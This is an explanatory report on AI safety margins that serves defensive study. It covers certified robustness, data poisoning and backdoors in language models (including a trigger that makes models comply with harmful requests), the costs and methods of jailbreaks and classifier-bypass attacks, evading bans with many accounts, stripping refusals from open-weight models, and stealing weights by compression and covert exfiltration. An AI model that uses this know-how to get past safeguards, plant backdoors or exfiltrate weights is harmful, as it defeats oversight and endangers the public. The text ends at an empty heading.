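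They also tested the best defence of the time for handwritten digits, which was designed to resist small changes. Altering only the background beat it every time, even though the digits stayed readable. Drawing a random line across the image usually worked within about six tries.

The cap on how much an attacker can alter a picture is therefore an assumption. A defender has no obvious way to enforce it, because the classifier receives only the finished picture and has no original to compare it with.

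The assumption still has some uses. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 paper, had helped introduce small changes as a toy problem. They are easy to score because a tiny change should never alter the correct label. Researchers hoped the solutions would carry over to harder problems, but by 2018 they had not. Some attackers also benefit from subtlety, since an inconspicuous change is easier to deny and may work for longer, but they can make a larger change if a small one fails.

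Brau and colleagues instead treat a small change as the worst possible noise in systems such as self-driving cars and tools for reading medical scans. Their argument does not need an attacker, so the certificate becomes more like a bridge's safety margin, and the quality of a camera might provide a realistic cap on the size of the change. The worst small change is very unlikely to occur by chance, so a certificate gives more protection than ordinary noise requires.

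### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model labels correctly with a certificate of at least a given size. A certificate guarantees only that the label will not change, so a wrong label can also be certified.

According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), the best current methods are smoothing and Lipschitz networks. Designers of a Lipschitz network limit how fast its scores can change as the picture changes. If the winning label leads by M points, and a change of size 1 can reduce the lead by at most √2 points, then no change smaller than M/√2 can change the label. Without this limit, a small change can erase a large lead. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's lead of 10.2 points vanished after a change of only 0.07, while a Lipschitz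 network kept its label for any change up to 0.24.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report the highest certified accuracy for Lipschitz networks at most of the sizes they tested, using models with up to two billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a leading 2025 network, and with the 2019 smoothing result. CIFAR-10 is a set of small pictures in ten categories.

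| Test set | Size of change | Method | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.14 | BRONet (2025) | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | LipNeXt (2026) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | LipNeXt (2026) | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | Smoothing (2019) | 57% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | BRONet (2025) | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | LipNeXt (2026) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
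| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | LipNeXt (2026) | 92.7% | 55.8% |

Smoothing still does better at size 1, but it has to label many noisy copies of each picture, whereas a Lipschitz network certifies a picture in one pass, without sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that a faster kind of smoothing reaches 76 percent on CIFAR-10 for changes whose absolute values add up to 3, compared with 29 percent for the best earlier method it lists. But this method replaces the network with a linear approximation around each picture, so the guarantee may be only as good as the approximation.

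None of these sizes is close to 43. The results also do not extend to chatbots, which run on a type of network called a transformer. A standard transformer has no limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer that anyone has certified at comparable sizes.

Software mistakes can also make a certificate wrong even when the proof behind it is correct. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in the reference program for one Lipschitz method. The program certified a model on 98.42 percent of test digits against changes of size up to 1.58, but attacks within that size succeeded more often than they could have if the certificates were correct. Some programs underestimate how fast a network's scores can change, which makes the certified radius too large.

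### Counting poisoned examples

An attacker can also plant harmful examples in a model's training data, which is called data poisoning. The aim is often a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a way to certify a classifier against poisoning. They split the training examples into groups, train a separate model on each group, and let the models vote on every new picture. A fixed rule assigns each example to a group according to its content alone, so adding or removing an example affects one group and changes at most one vote. A vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. Apart from ties, the number of additions and removals a label can withstand is therefore

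C = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

Suppose 1,200 models vote on a picture of a road sign. "Stop" gets 701 votes, "yield" gets 300, and the other 199 are spread across other labels. Half the gap between the top two is 200.5, so the "stop" label withstands 200 poisoned examples. At worst, each would switch one vote from "stop" to "yield", leaving "stop" ahead by 501 to 500, and one more could reverse the result. Altering an existing example counts as a removal and an addition, so the label withstands only 100 alterations.

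More groups mean more votes, but each model has less to learn from. Levine and Feizi used 1,200 models on a set of 60,000 handwritten digits and certified at least half of the test images against 448 additions or removals, with 96 percent accuracy. With 3,000 models, the figure rose to 509 but accuracy fell to 93 percent. On CIFAR-10, which was much harder, 50 models tolerated nine poisoned examples with 70 percent accuracy, while 250 models tolerated only five with 56 percent accuracy.

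According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), these certificates also cover backdoors, provided the trigger does not work on a model trained on clean data.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a model needs n clean examples to learn a task, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If this is correct, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence. More clean data would also provide a real margin, since ten times as much could support ten times as many voting models.

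### 250 documents

Developers of language models normally train a single model on all their text, so no vote among models protects it. They might still hope that a large amount of clean text would dilute a small amount of poison. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters.

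The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter, so the larger models in that group had far more clean data. The other half were smaller models that got either half or twice that amount per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets.

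A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked on models of every size. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, or how unpredictable the text is. An increase of 50 means noticeably worse text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in every size of model. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

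In the experiment, the capacity stayed between 100 and 250 documents while the clean text grew more than twentyfold. If an attacker had needed 0.1 percent of the data, the capacity would have grown in proportion to the clean text, and poisoning the largest model would have taken 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same average length. One possible reason the capacity did not grow is that larger models learn from fewer examples. Extra clean text is therefore not a margin against this attack, and collecting it may raise the attacker's cap, because a larger collection draws on more places where an attacker can publish.

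Voting is an alternative, but its certificate can never exceed half the number of models, so withstanding 250 poisoned documents would take at least 500 models, nearly all in agreement. Dividing the largest model's training text among 500 models would give each one 520 million tokens, less than a tenth of the smallest training set in the experiment.

In fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, the number of poisoned examples also mattered most. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

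The 250-document result has limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and 13 billion parameters is small for a language model today. In a related test, the trigger made a model switch to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

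*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) provides some evidence that it can. In models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, a backdoor planted at the start survived all the later training on clean data. General test scores hardly changed, so they would not have revealed the backdoor. However, the poison made up 0.1 percent of the data, a far larger share than 250 documents represent, and another way of writing the poison produced a much weaker backdoor.

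### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can also make an attack work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can sometimes pick up a trait from such data if it started as a copy of the model that wrote it. A fresh copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these poisoned lists never answered in German. Another copy, trained on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones written for other users, answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never when it did not. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German at most 4 percent of the time.

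The likely explanation is that the clean lists show the model what to associate with German. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, and the model tends to link German to the task. The clean lists have the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the better clue. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple formula for the share of the trait that the trigger brings out, when the clean examples closely match the poisoned ones:

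L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, a is the model's resistance to linking the trait to the task, and c is its resistance to linking the trait to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), L is 3 percent for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76 percent when 100,000 clean ones are added. These figures are close to the 0 and 72 percent in the experiment.

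The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. The researchers trained models on examples of cheating on a task, under a prompt that asked for cheating. When all the examples were poisoned, 6.7 percent of answers under that prompt were misaligned, meaning harmful or otherwise contrary to what the developers wanted, compared with 4.3 percent before training. When four-fifths of the examples were clean, 15.7 percent of answers were misaligned.

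Dilution sometimes protects a model. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the model produced no German, and the effect weakened again at extreme dilution. Clarke and colleagues also cite an earlier study of preference data, which records people's judgments of which of two answers is better. In that study, poisoning less than about 5 percent of the data failed to create a backdoor that worked on all harmful requests. Clarke and colleagues' own language experiments used only two small models and did not cover training from scratch. Still, a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data on its own could find nothing wrong with it and then create a backdoor by mixing it with clean data.

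### Who can add to the training data?

Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document study, argues that an attacker's main obstacle is getting documents into the training data, rather than the number of documents needed. An attacker who could get one web page included could make that page longer, so the cap depends on access to the training data.

That cap looks high on the open web. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, which would amount to 0.27 percent of a typical training set. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.27 percent would be about 700 million tokens, more than 1,600 times what the 250 documents contained. The developer's filters may remove much of that text, but they would have to remove nearly all of it. The attacker has to choose the poison before the developer inspects the data and tests the model,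 which gives the developer an advantage.

A developer can lower the cap on poisoned documents by using only selected sources, but an attacker who can edit one of those sources can still poison the data. Replacing web pages with text from other AI models does not remove the danger either. Clarke and colleagues warn that a model with an unintended trait could pass it on through its output, even without an attacker.

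Companies also pay people to write and label examples for fine-tuning. An attacker could take such a job, though Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied this route less. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) considers attackers who can reach both fine-tuning examples and preference data, so checking only one stage may not be enough.

For ordinary image labelling, the owner could combine an enforceable cap with a certificate. Levine and Feizi's method also has a version for attackers who can change labels but not pictures. On CIFAR-10, it certified at least half of the test images against up to 392 false labels, with 89 percent accuracy. If the owner let each worker label no more than 300 of the 50,000 training pictures, one dishonest worker could not change the result for those images, but two working together might. The owner would also have to check that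 every worker is a different person, since someone with two accounts could submit 600 labels.

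## Jailbreaks: the price of getting past a model's safeguards

Nobody has certified a chatbot against attack at useful sizes, so developers learn how strong its safeguards are mainly by having people try to break them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it answers a request its developer wants it to refuse, such as a request for help with a biological weapon. The load is the expert time, money or queries (prompts sent to the model) that an attacker spends on finding a jailbreak. The capacity is how much of that load the safeguards withstand before the attacker succeeds.

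The developer of a commercial chatbot usually trains the model to refuse harmful requests, adds separate programs called classifiers that block dangerous conversations, and closes the accounts of people who keep trying. Testers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking. Someone building a weapon would have many questions, and a universal jailbreak would save them from having to find a new jailbreak for each one.

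### Hours of expert time

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks the safeguards of leading models and reports the weaknesses to their developers. By December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

Jailbreaking had become much harder, though. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. If the expert's time costs $200 an hour, the price of breaking a model rose from about $33 to more than $1,400.

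Many people could afford $1,400, but few have an expert's skill, and AISI expects a novice to take far longer. But only one expert has to succeed, because once a universal jailbreak is public, anyone can copy it until the developer blocks it. The 10-minute attack was cheap because it used a jailbreak that was already public.

Both of AISI's figures are for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended domains. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. General ability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks, and AISI concluded that the developer's investment in defences mattered most.

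AISI's later tests gave similar results. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, which was probably GPT-5.5.

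### Putting a price on a jailbreak

Hours are an awkward unit because they depend so much on the expert. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimate the cost in dollars instead. Their team at FAR.AI gathered 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million candidate jailbreaks.

In June and July 2026 the team tested 1,000 random candidates and 500 that an experienced tester had put together. A candidate counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the 72 harmful requests in one of five domains.

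The dollar metric imagines a thrifty attacker who picks candidates at random. The attacker tries each one on eight requests and drops it unless it works on at least four. Survivors get a full test of 103 requests, and the attacker stops at the first candidate that passes. The expected cost is roughly

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried

The price per attempt is what the developer charges for the text that the model reads and writes.

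Each candidate jailbreak is first tried on eight requests, and those that survive are tried on 95 more, for a full test of 103. If a share s survives the first eight, the average number of attempts per candidate is 8 + s × 95. The researchers chose 103 requests so that the test would usually accept a jailbreak that works 85 percent of the time and seldom accept one that works only 75 percent of the time.

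The rarer universal jailbreaks are, the more candidates an attacker has to try. If 1 percent of candidates are universal, the attacker tries 100 on average. Suppose each attempt costs 2 cents and 5 percent of candidates survive the first eight requests. An average candidate then takes 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts and costs 25.5 cents, so finding a universal jailbreak costs $25.50 on average.

Timm and colleagues also raise their estimate of the price when the successful candidates closely resemble one another, reasoning that ten versions of one idea expose a model less than ten different ideas do. This correction probably overstates what an attacker would pay, because an attacker picking at random would find one of ten near-copies as quickly as one of ten unrelated jailbreaks. The reasoning does seem right for a developer, who might block all ten versions with a single fix.

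The table gives the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak in each domain.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |
| Biological | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |
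| Hacking | $206 | $581 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |

FAR.AI's headline figures are lower, at about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each is a simple average, the cost of the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found that were universal in at least one domain. The search found 63 such jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini, but none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

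An attacker whom Claude refuses to help with explosives can spend about $164 on Grok instead, so Claude's stronger safeguards matter only for abilities that Grok lacks. The exception was biology, where the team found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. Grok 4.3, an earlier version, had ten in biology when the expert chose the candidates, while Grok 4.5 had none. In every other domain, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

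### How much the attacker knows

The price is much lower for an experienced attacker. Of the expert's 500 candidates, 385 (77 percent) were universal in at least one domain on Grok and 231 (46 percent) on Gemini, compared with 6.3 and 1.8 percent of the random candidates. An attacker with the same experience would need an average of one to two candidates for Grok and about two for Gemini. Most of the estimated price therefore comes from not knowing what works.

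For other attackers, the estimates may be too low, because they cover only an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and leave out the labour of building them. The researchers also did not check whether the models' answers were accurate, so an attacker might pay for a jailbreak and get bad advice. However, they point to recent evidence that more capable models lose less of their ability when jailbroken.

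When checked against human judgments, the automated graders missed 24 percent of successful answers and counted 2 percent of failures as successes. Some candidate jailbreaks that scored just below the 75 percent threshold may therefore have been universal.

### What "above $14,200" covers

When a search finds no jailbreaks, there is no measured success rate from which to calculate a price. Timm and colleagues instead use the rule of thumb that if none of n random tries succeeds, the true success rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 failures, the rate is probably below 0.3 percent, so an attacker would need to try at least 333 candidates on average to find one that works. They use this kind of bound to calculate a minimum price of $14,200 per domain.

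That minimum is the same for all four models, even though their developers charge different prices. It therefore cannot show whether Claude is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is harder to break than Grok in biology. It is also consistent with many undiscovered jailbreaks. In a pool of 100 million candidates, 0.3 percent would be 300,000.

More importantly, the minimum applies only to attacks from FAR.AI's pool. The researchers left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's replies. They expected these attacks to be particularly effective against the strongest models, but running them for every candidate would have cost too much. FAR.AI therefore calls its test a "minimal standard" and warns that passing it does not make a model secure.

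*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and three other models judged the results by majority vote. Both Claude models resisted most attacks. Their failures came mainly from adaptive attacks, while fixed disguises for harmful requests almost never worked. FAR.AI's pool contained only fixed attacks, so it may have tested these models only against the kind of attack they resist best.

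### Breaking a classifier for $330

AISI has published the price of one adaptive attack. In February 2026, its *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated method that found universal jailbreaks for two leading classifier defences, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Those classifiers had reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, and human testers had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking them with only one complete success.

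The scores in the table measure how many of the required technical details appeared in answers to harmful biology questions that the researchers had not used to develop the jailbreak.

| Defence | Cost of the attack | Queries | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | $330 | 660,000 | 25.5%, or 68% with better prompting |
| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | $210 | 800,000 | 75.6% |

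These prices are not directly comparable with FAR.AI's minimum, because AISI attacked defences on older models. But they show that the cost of one kind of attack may be a poor guide to the cost of another. More than 3,700 hours of human effort, which would cost over $740,000 at $200 an hour, produced one complete success, while the automated attack produced another for $330.

The $330 excludes development, which took AISI months. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the method, even with AISI's help. If three people had worked for four months at $15,000 a month each, development would have cost $180,000, more than 500 times as much as the final attack. As with EFF's code-breaking machine, later attackers who obtain the design pay only to run it. AISI withheld the code and some details to make the method harder to copy.

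AISI notes that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers, who have less time and send fewer queries. This is a sensible aim, since most people who might want a weapon could not do months of original research. But like the nuclear regulator's design basis threat, this aim puts no limit on stronger attackers. The protection also depends on the attack method staying hard to copy. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have counted as a universal jailbreak under its bounty programme, which pays people for finding such weaknesses.

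Anthropic's newer classifiers did better in human testing. Over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The new system adds only about 1 percent to computing costs, compared with 23.7 percent for the old one, and in a month of real use it refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries. This safety margin is still harder to extend than an encryption key. AISI's automated attack also used more than three times as many attempts as the human testers, so their results give limited reassurance about an attack of that size.

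### Are bans the real cap?

Each query in AISI's attack cost about a twentieth of a cent or less, so money was hardly an obstacle. An ordinary customer would have had more trouble sending 660,000 queries without attracting attention. At one query a second, the attack would take nearly eight days, and the classifier would flag many of the queries as harmful. AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans, but it expects the developers would probably have banned ordinary accounts for so many flags.

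Like a cash machine that keeps the card, a ban limits the attempts on each account, so the attacker has to find more accounts:

accounts needed = queries needed / queries allowed before a ban

If the developer bans each account after 100 queries, an attack of 660,000 queries takes 6,600 accounts. At $10 an account, the price rises from $330 to more than $66,000. If the developer bans each account only after 10,000 queries, the attack takes 66 accounts, which add $660. The cap's strength therefore depends on how quickly the developer reacts and how much a new account costs. One person posing as many customers is a Sybil attack, which Bitcoin guards against by making mining expensive.

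AISI recommends monitoring traffic as a whole, because a suspicious pattern may appear only across many queries. Such monitoring could also help a developer link accounts that belong to the same attacker. Both companies added measures against AISI's method after learning of it. AISI's accounts were exempt, so its experiment did not measure how far an ordinary attacker would have got.

Another reason OpenAI relies on bans is that someone making a biological weapon would probably need repeated help at many stages, as the company explains in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with its most capable model at the time. One harmful answer may therefore matter less than a long series of them. If each harmful exchange had a 5 percent chance of leading to a ban, an attacker who needed 50 exchanges would have only about an 8 percent chance of finishing on one account.

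The attacker could spread those exchanges across several accounts, and OpenAI considers this possibility in its planning for cyberattacks. Business customers create another difficulty because thousands of people may use the model through one company's account. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier to each user's traffic so it can act against one person without cutting off everyone else. If an account seems risky but may be legitimate, OpenAI can also make the model more cautious or restrict certain abilities instead of banning the user.

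Bans limit the search for a jailbreak much more than its later use. Someone who gets a finished jailbreak from another person may need only a few queries for each question. To stop that attacker, the developer has to recognize the harmful conversations or learn of the jailbreak and block it.

### What developers found in 2026

OpenAI accepts that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" finding them. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it ran automated searches for weaknesses. One part of this work used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost about $400,000. Both figures count only the computing used by the model under attack.

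The searches found new jailbreaks that helped develop cyberattacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. An outsider would probably have had to spend more to get the same results, because OpenAI's testers could see the model's reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies. Four outside firms could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt, and they found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

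OpenAI also tested the model without its classifiers. GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2 percent of a set of jailbreak prompts about severe biological risks, compared with 10.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors the newer model because OpenAI built the prompts to break older ones. Even with a 98.2 percent refusal rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about an 84 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In another test, OpenAI therefore allows attackers several attempts and counts the model as successful only if it resists them all.

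Anthropic uses "safety margin" in a different sense when describing Claude Fable 5's safeguards against hacking, to mean that the classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. An attacker then has to make a harmful request look clearly safe, not just borderline. The classifiers also stop honest users from getting help with some legitimate security work. A wider margin of this kind should make a jailbreak harder to find, but its width does not show how many more hours or dollars the search would take.

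Anthropic chose a wider margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. "Critical" is the top level of a draft scale that Anthropic proposed for hacking jailbreaks, so the finding does not rule out less serious ones. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much an attacker gains, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to obtain. The score for ease of obtaining ranges from zero for a jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to the maximum for a public one, so a jailbreak can become more severe overnight if someone publishes it.

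People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards soon after its launch, but Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. A model might give one harmful answer and still be far from FAR.AI's threshold of 75 percent, so its measured capacity depends on what the tester counts as a jailbreak.

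### When anyone can download the model

Bans and monitoring work only while the developer runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, where nobody counts their attempts or closes their account. AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and the user can run the model without the classifiers. If someone finds a new weakness, the developer cannot fix the copies that people already have.

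In AISI's hacking tests, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past these refusals by asking a few more times. FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of the same model to write many of the harmful requests for its study. It also used open-weight models to rate some of those requests, because closed models often refused.

A developer can still try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. Researchers measure tamper resistance by how much fine-tuning it takes to put that knowledge back. The load is the amount of fine-tuning the attacker can do, measured in training steps or tokens of text, and the capacity is the most fine-tuning the model can undergo without regaining the dangerous ability.

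O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text about biological threats from the training data and then training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models substantially resisted as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about such threats. They were more than ten times as resistant as models treated with earlier methods, which tried to remove or suppress the knowledge after training. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

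The computing for a training budget of 300 million tokens is cheap. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, or 1.2 × 10^19 in this case. One A100 running at 40 percent of its top speed could finish in a little over a day, for about $55 at $2 an hour. A larger model would cost more, but collecting enough suitable text and knowing how to use it are probably harder. If so, the cap comes from access to data and expertise, and it will weaken if someone publishes a ready-made dataset or an altered model.

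Later evidence on filtering training data is mixed. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering was effective and selective for open-weight protein models, which work with biological molecules instead of ordinary text. But the protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Filtering may also be less useful against hacking, because hackers use many of the same skills as ordinary programmers.

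Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer simulated attacks, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

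Open-weight models can also be cheaper to use. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with either Claude model. At the developers' advertised prices, the same amount of text would have cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek didn't get as far.

These gaps may not last. AISI cautions that they do not show whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. If an open-weight model catches up, an attacker no longer needs to jailbreak the closed one. Until then, the closed model's safeguards give defenders time to find and fix the software flaws that attackers would use the model to exploit.

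## Model theft: caps on bandwidth, budgets and accounts

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can use the model as freely as an open-weight one, with no classifiers or bans. Developers try to prevent this by limiting how fast data can leave their computers and by making a break-in too expensive for most attackers. A rival who can't get the weights may still train an imitation on the model's answers, but is limited by how many questions they can ask before the developer cuts them off.

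### How long it takes to copy the weights

A leading model's weights are so large that a thief needs time to send them out over a network. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes (GB) leave a data centre, no attacker can steal more than 10 GB, however they got in. The load is the data the thief sends out, and the capacity is the size of the weights, since part of a model is worth far less than the whole. The cap is the amount the thief can send before somebody notices.

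Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes. The weights take up 2,000 GB. If the developer lets 10 GB a day leave the computers that hold the weights, and a thief uses the whole allowance, the theft takes 200 days.

Compression reduces the amount of data a thief has to move. Developers already shrink models up to fourfold so that they run more cheaply, and a thief who did the same would finish in 50 days. A thief can compress the model further, because it doesn't have to work in its compressed form. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small model about 16-fold and then repaired it with extra training. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. They give a range of 16-fold to 100-fold, but the evidence for the upper end is weaker because it comes from measuring how closely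 a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals, without fully testing that model afterwards.

The table applies these figures to the 2-terabyte model. The last two columns give the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed in T days, which is (1 − p)^T if the developer has a fixed chance, p, of noticing each day.

| Compression | Data to send | Time at 10 GB a day | Thief finishes if p is 2% | Thief finishes if p is 0.1% |
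|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 GB | 200 days | 2% | 82% |
| 4-fold | 500 GB | 50 days | 36% | 95% |
| 16-fold | 125 GB | 12.5 days | 78% | 99% |
| 100-fold | 20 GB | 2 days | 96% | 99.8% |

Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1 percent daily chance of detection, because attackers would adjust their activity to avoid notice. At that rate a thief usually gets away even with uncompressed weights, so an upload limit gives little protection without good detection. If the thief compresses the weights 16-fold, the developer would also have to lower the limit to 0.625 GB a day to make the theft take 200 days again.

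### Customers need bandwidth too

A popular service can't easily set its cap that low, because it also has to send answers to its users. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. That adds up to 3 terabytes a day, more than the size of the 2-terabyte model.

A thief who hid stolen data among the answers could use only a small part of this traffic. The researchers assume that the thief controls up to 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the data sent to them. Stealing an uncompressed model of 1.8 trillion parameters would then take about 6,000 days if the service sent only text. It would take 118 days if each user also received one picture a day, and less than four hours if they received half an hour each of speech and video as well. A company can therefore raise the limit on how fast a thief can steal its model by launching a new product. Brown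 and colleagues suggest keeping the computers that hold the language model's weights apart from those that send out the finished pictures and video.

Another remedy is to compress the model's answers and set a tighter limit, which works because text is much easier to compress than weights. For the most capable models, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests going further by having a weaker model write the replies and send the stronger one a limited number of questions that can be answered in very few bits. If each reply needed ten yes-or-no answers, 100 million replies a day would require 125 megabytes from the stronger model. Copying 2 terabytes of weights at that rate would take about 44 years, or 160 days if the weights were compressed 100-fold.

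Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) announced that the company had introduced "preliminary" upload limits, but gave no figure for them and called them experimental. Anthropic expects the limits eventually to be low enough that a thief would struggle to get the model weights out unnoticed, even after breaking deep into its systems. That would work only if the thief could not lift the limits. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), recommends hardware-enforced limits for companies that want to stop most state attackers. An intruder who controls only the software should not be able to change them.

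### Thefts that avoid the network

An upload limit does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a 2-terabyte drive, which fits in a pocket. Brown and colleagues leave such insiders out of their analysis. Anthropic requires employees who need access to the weights to get time-limited approval from a second person, so a dishonest employee needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. RAND also advises keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, since a forgotten copy may be on a system with no upload limit.

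Some valuable secrets are much smaller than the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the theft of methods for building better models. Between 2012 and 2023, improved methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a rate that would cut it to an eighth in two years. Bandwidth limits can't stop a researcher from giving away a method in a conversation, although the thief still needs the chips, data and engineers to use it.

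Brown and colleagues also tried to make the weights harder to steal. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress, which is very little compared with a 16-fold reduction. They had more success with a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. This could help a company trace a theft but would not prevent one. The watermark survived further training, but they did not test it against someone deliberately trying to remove it.

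### RAND's five attackers

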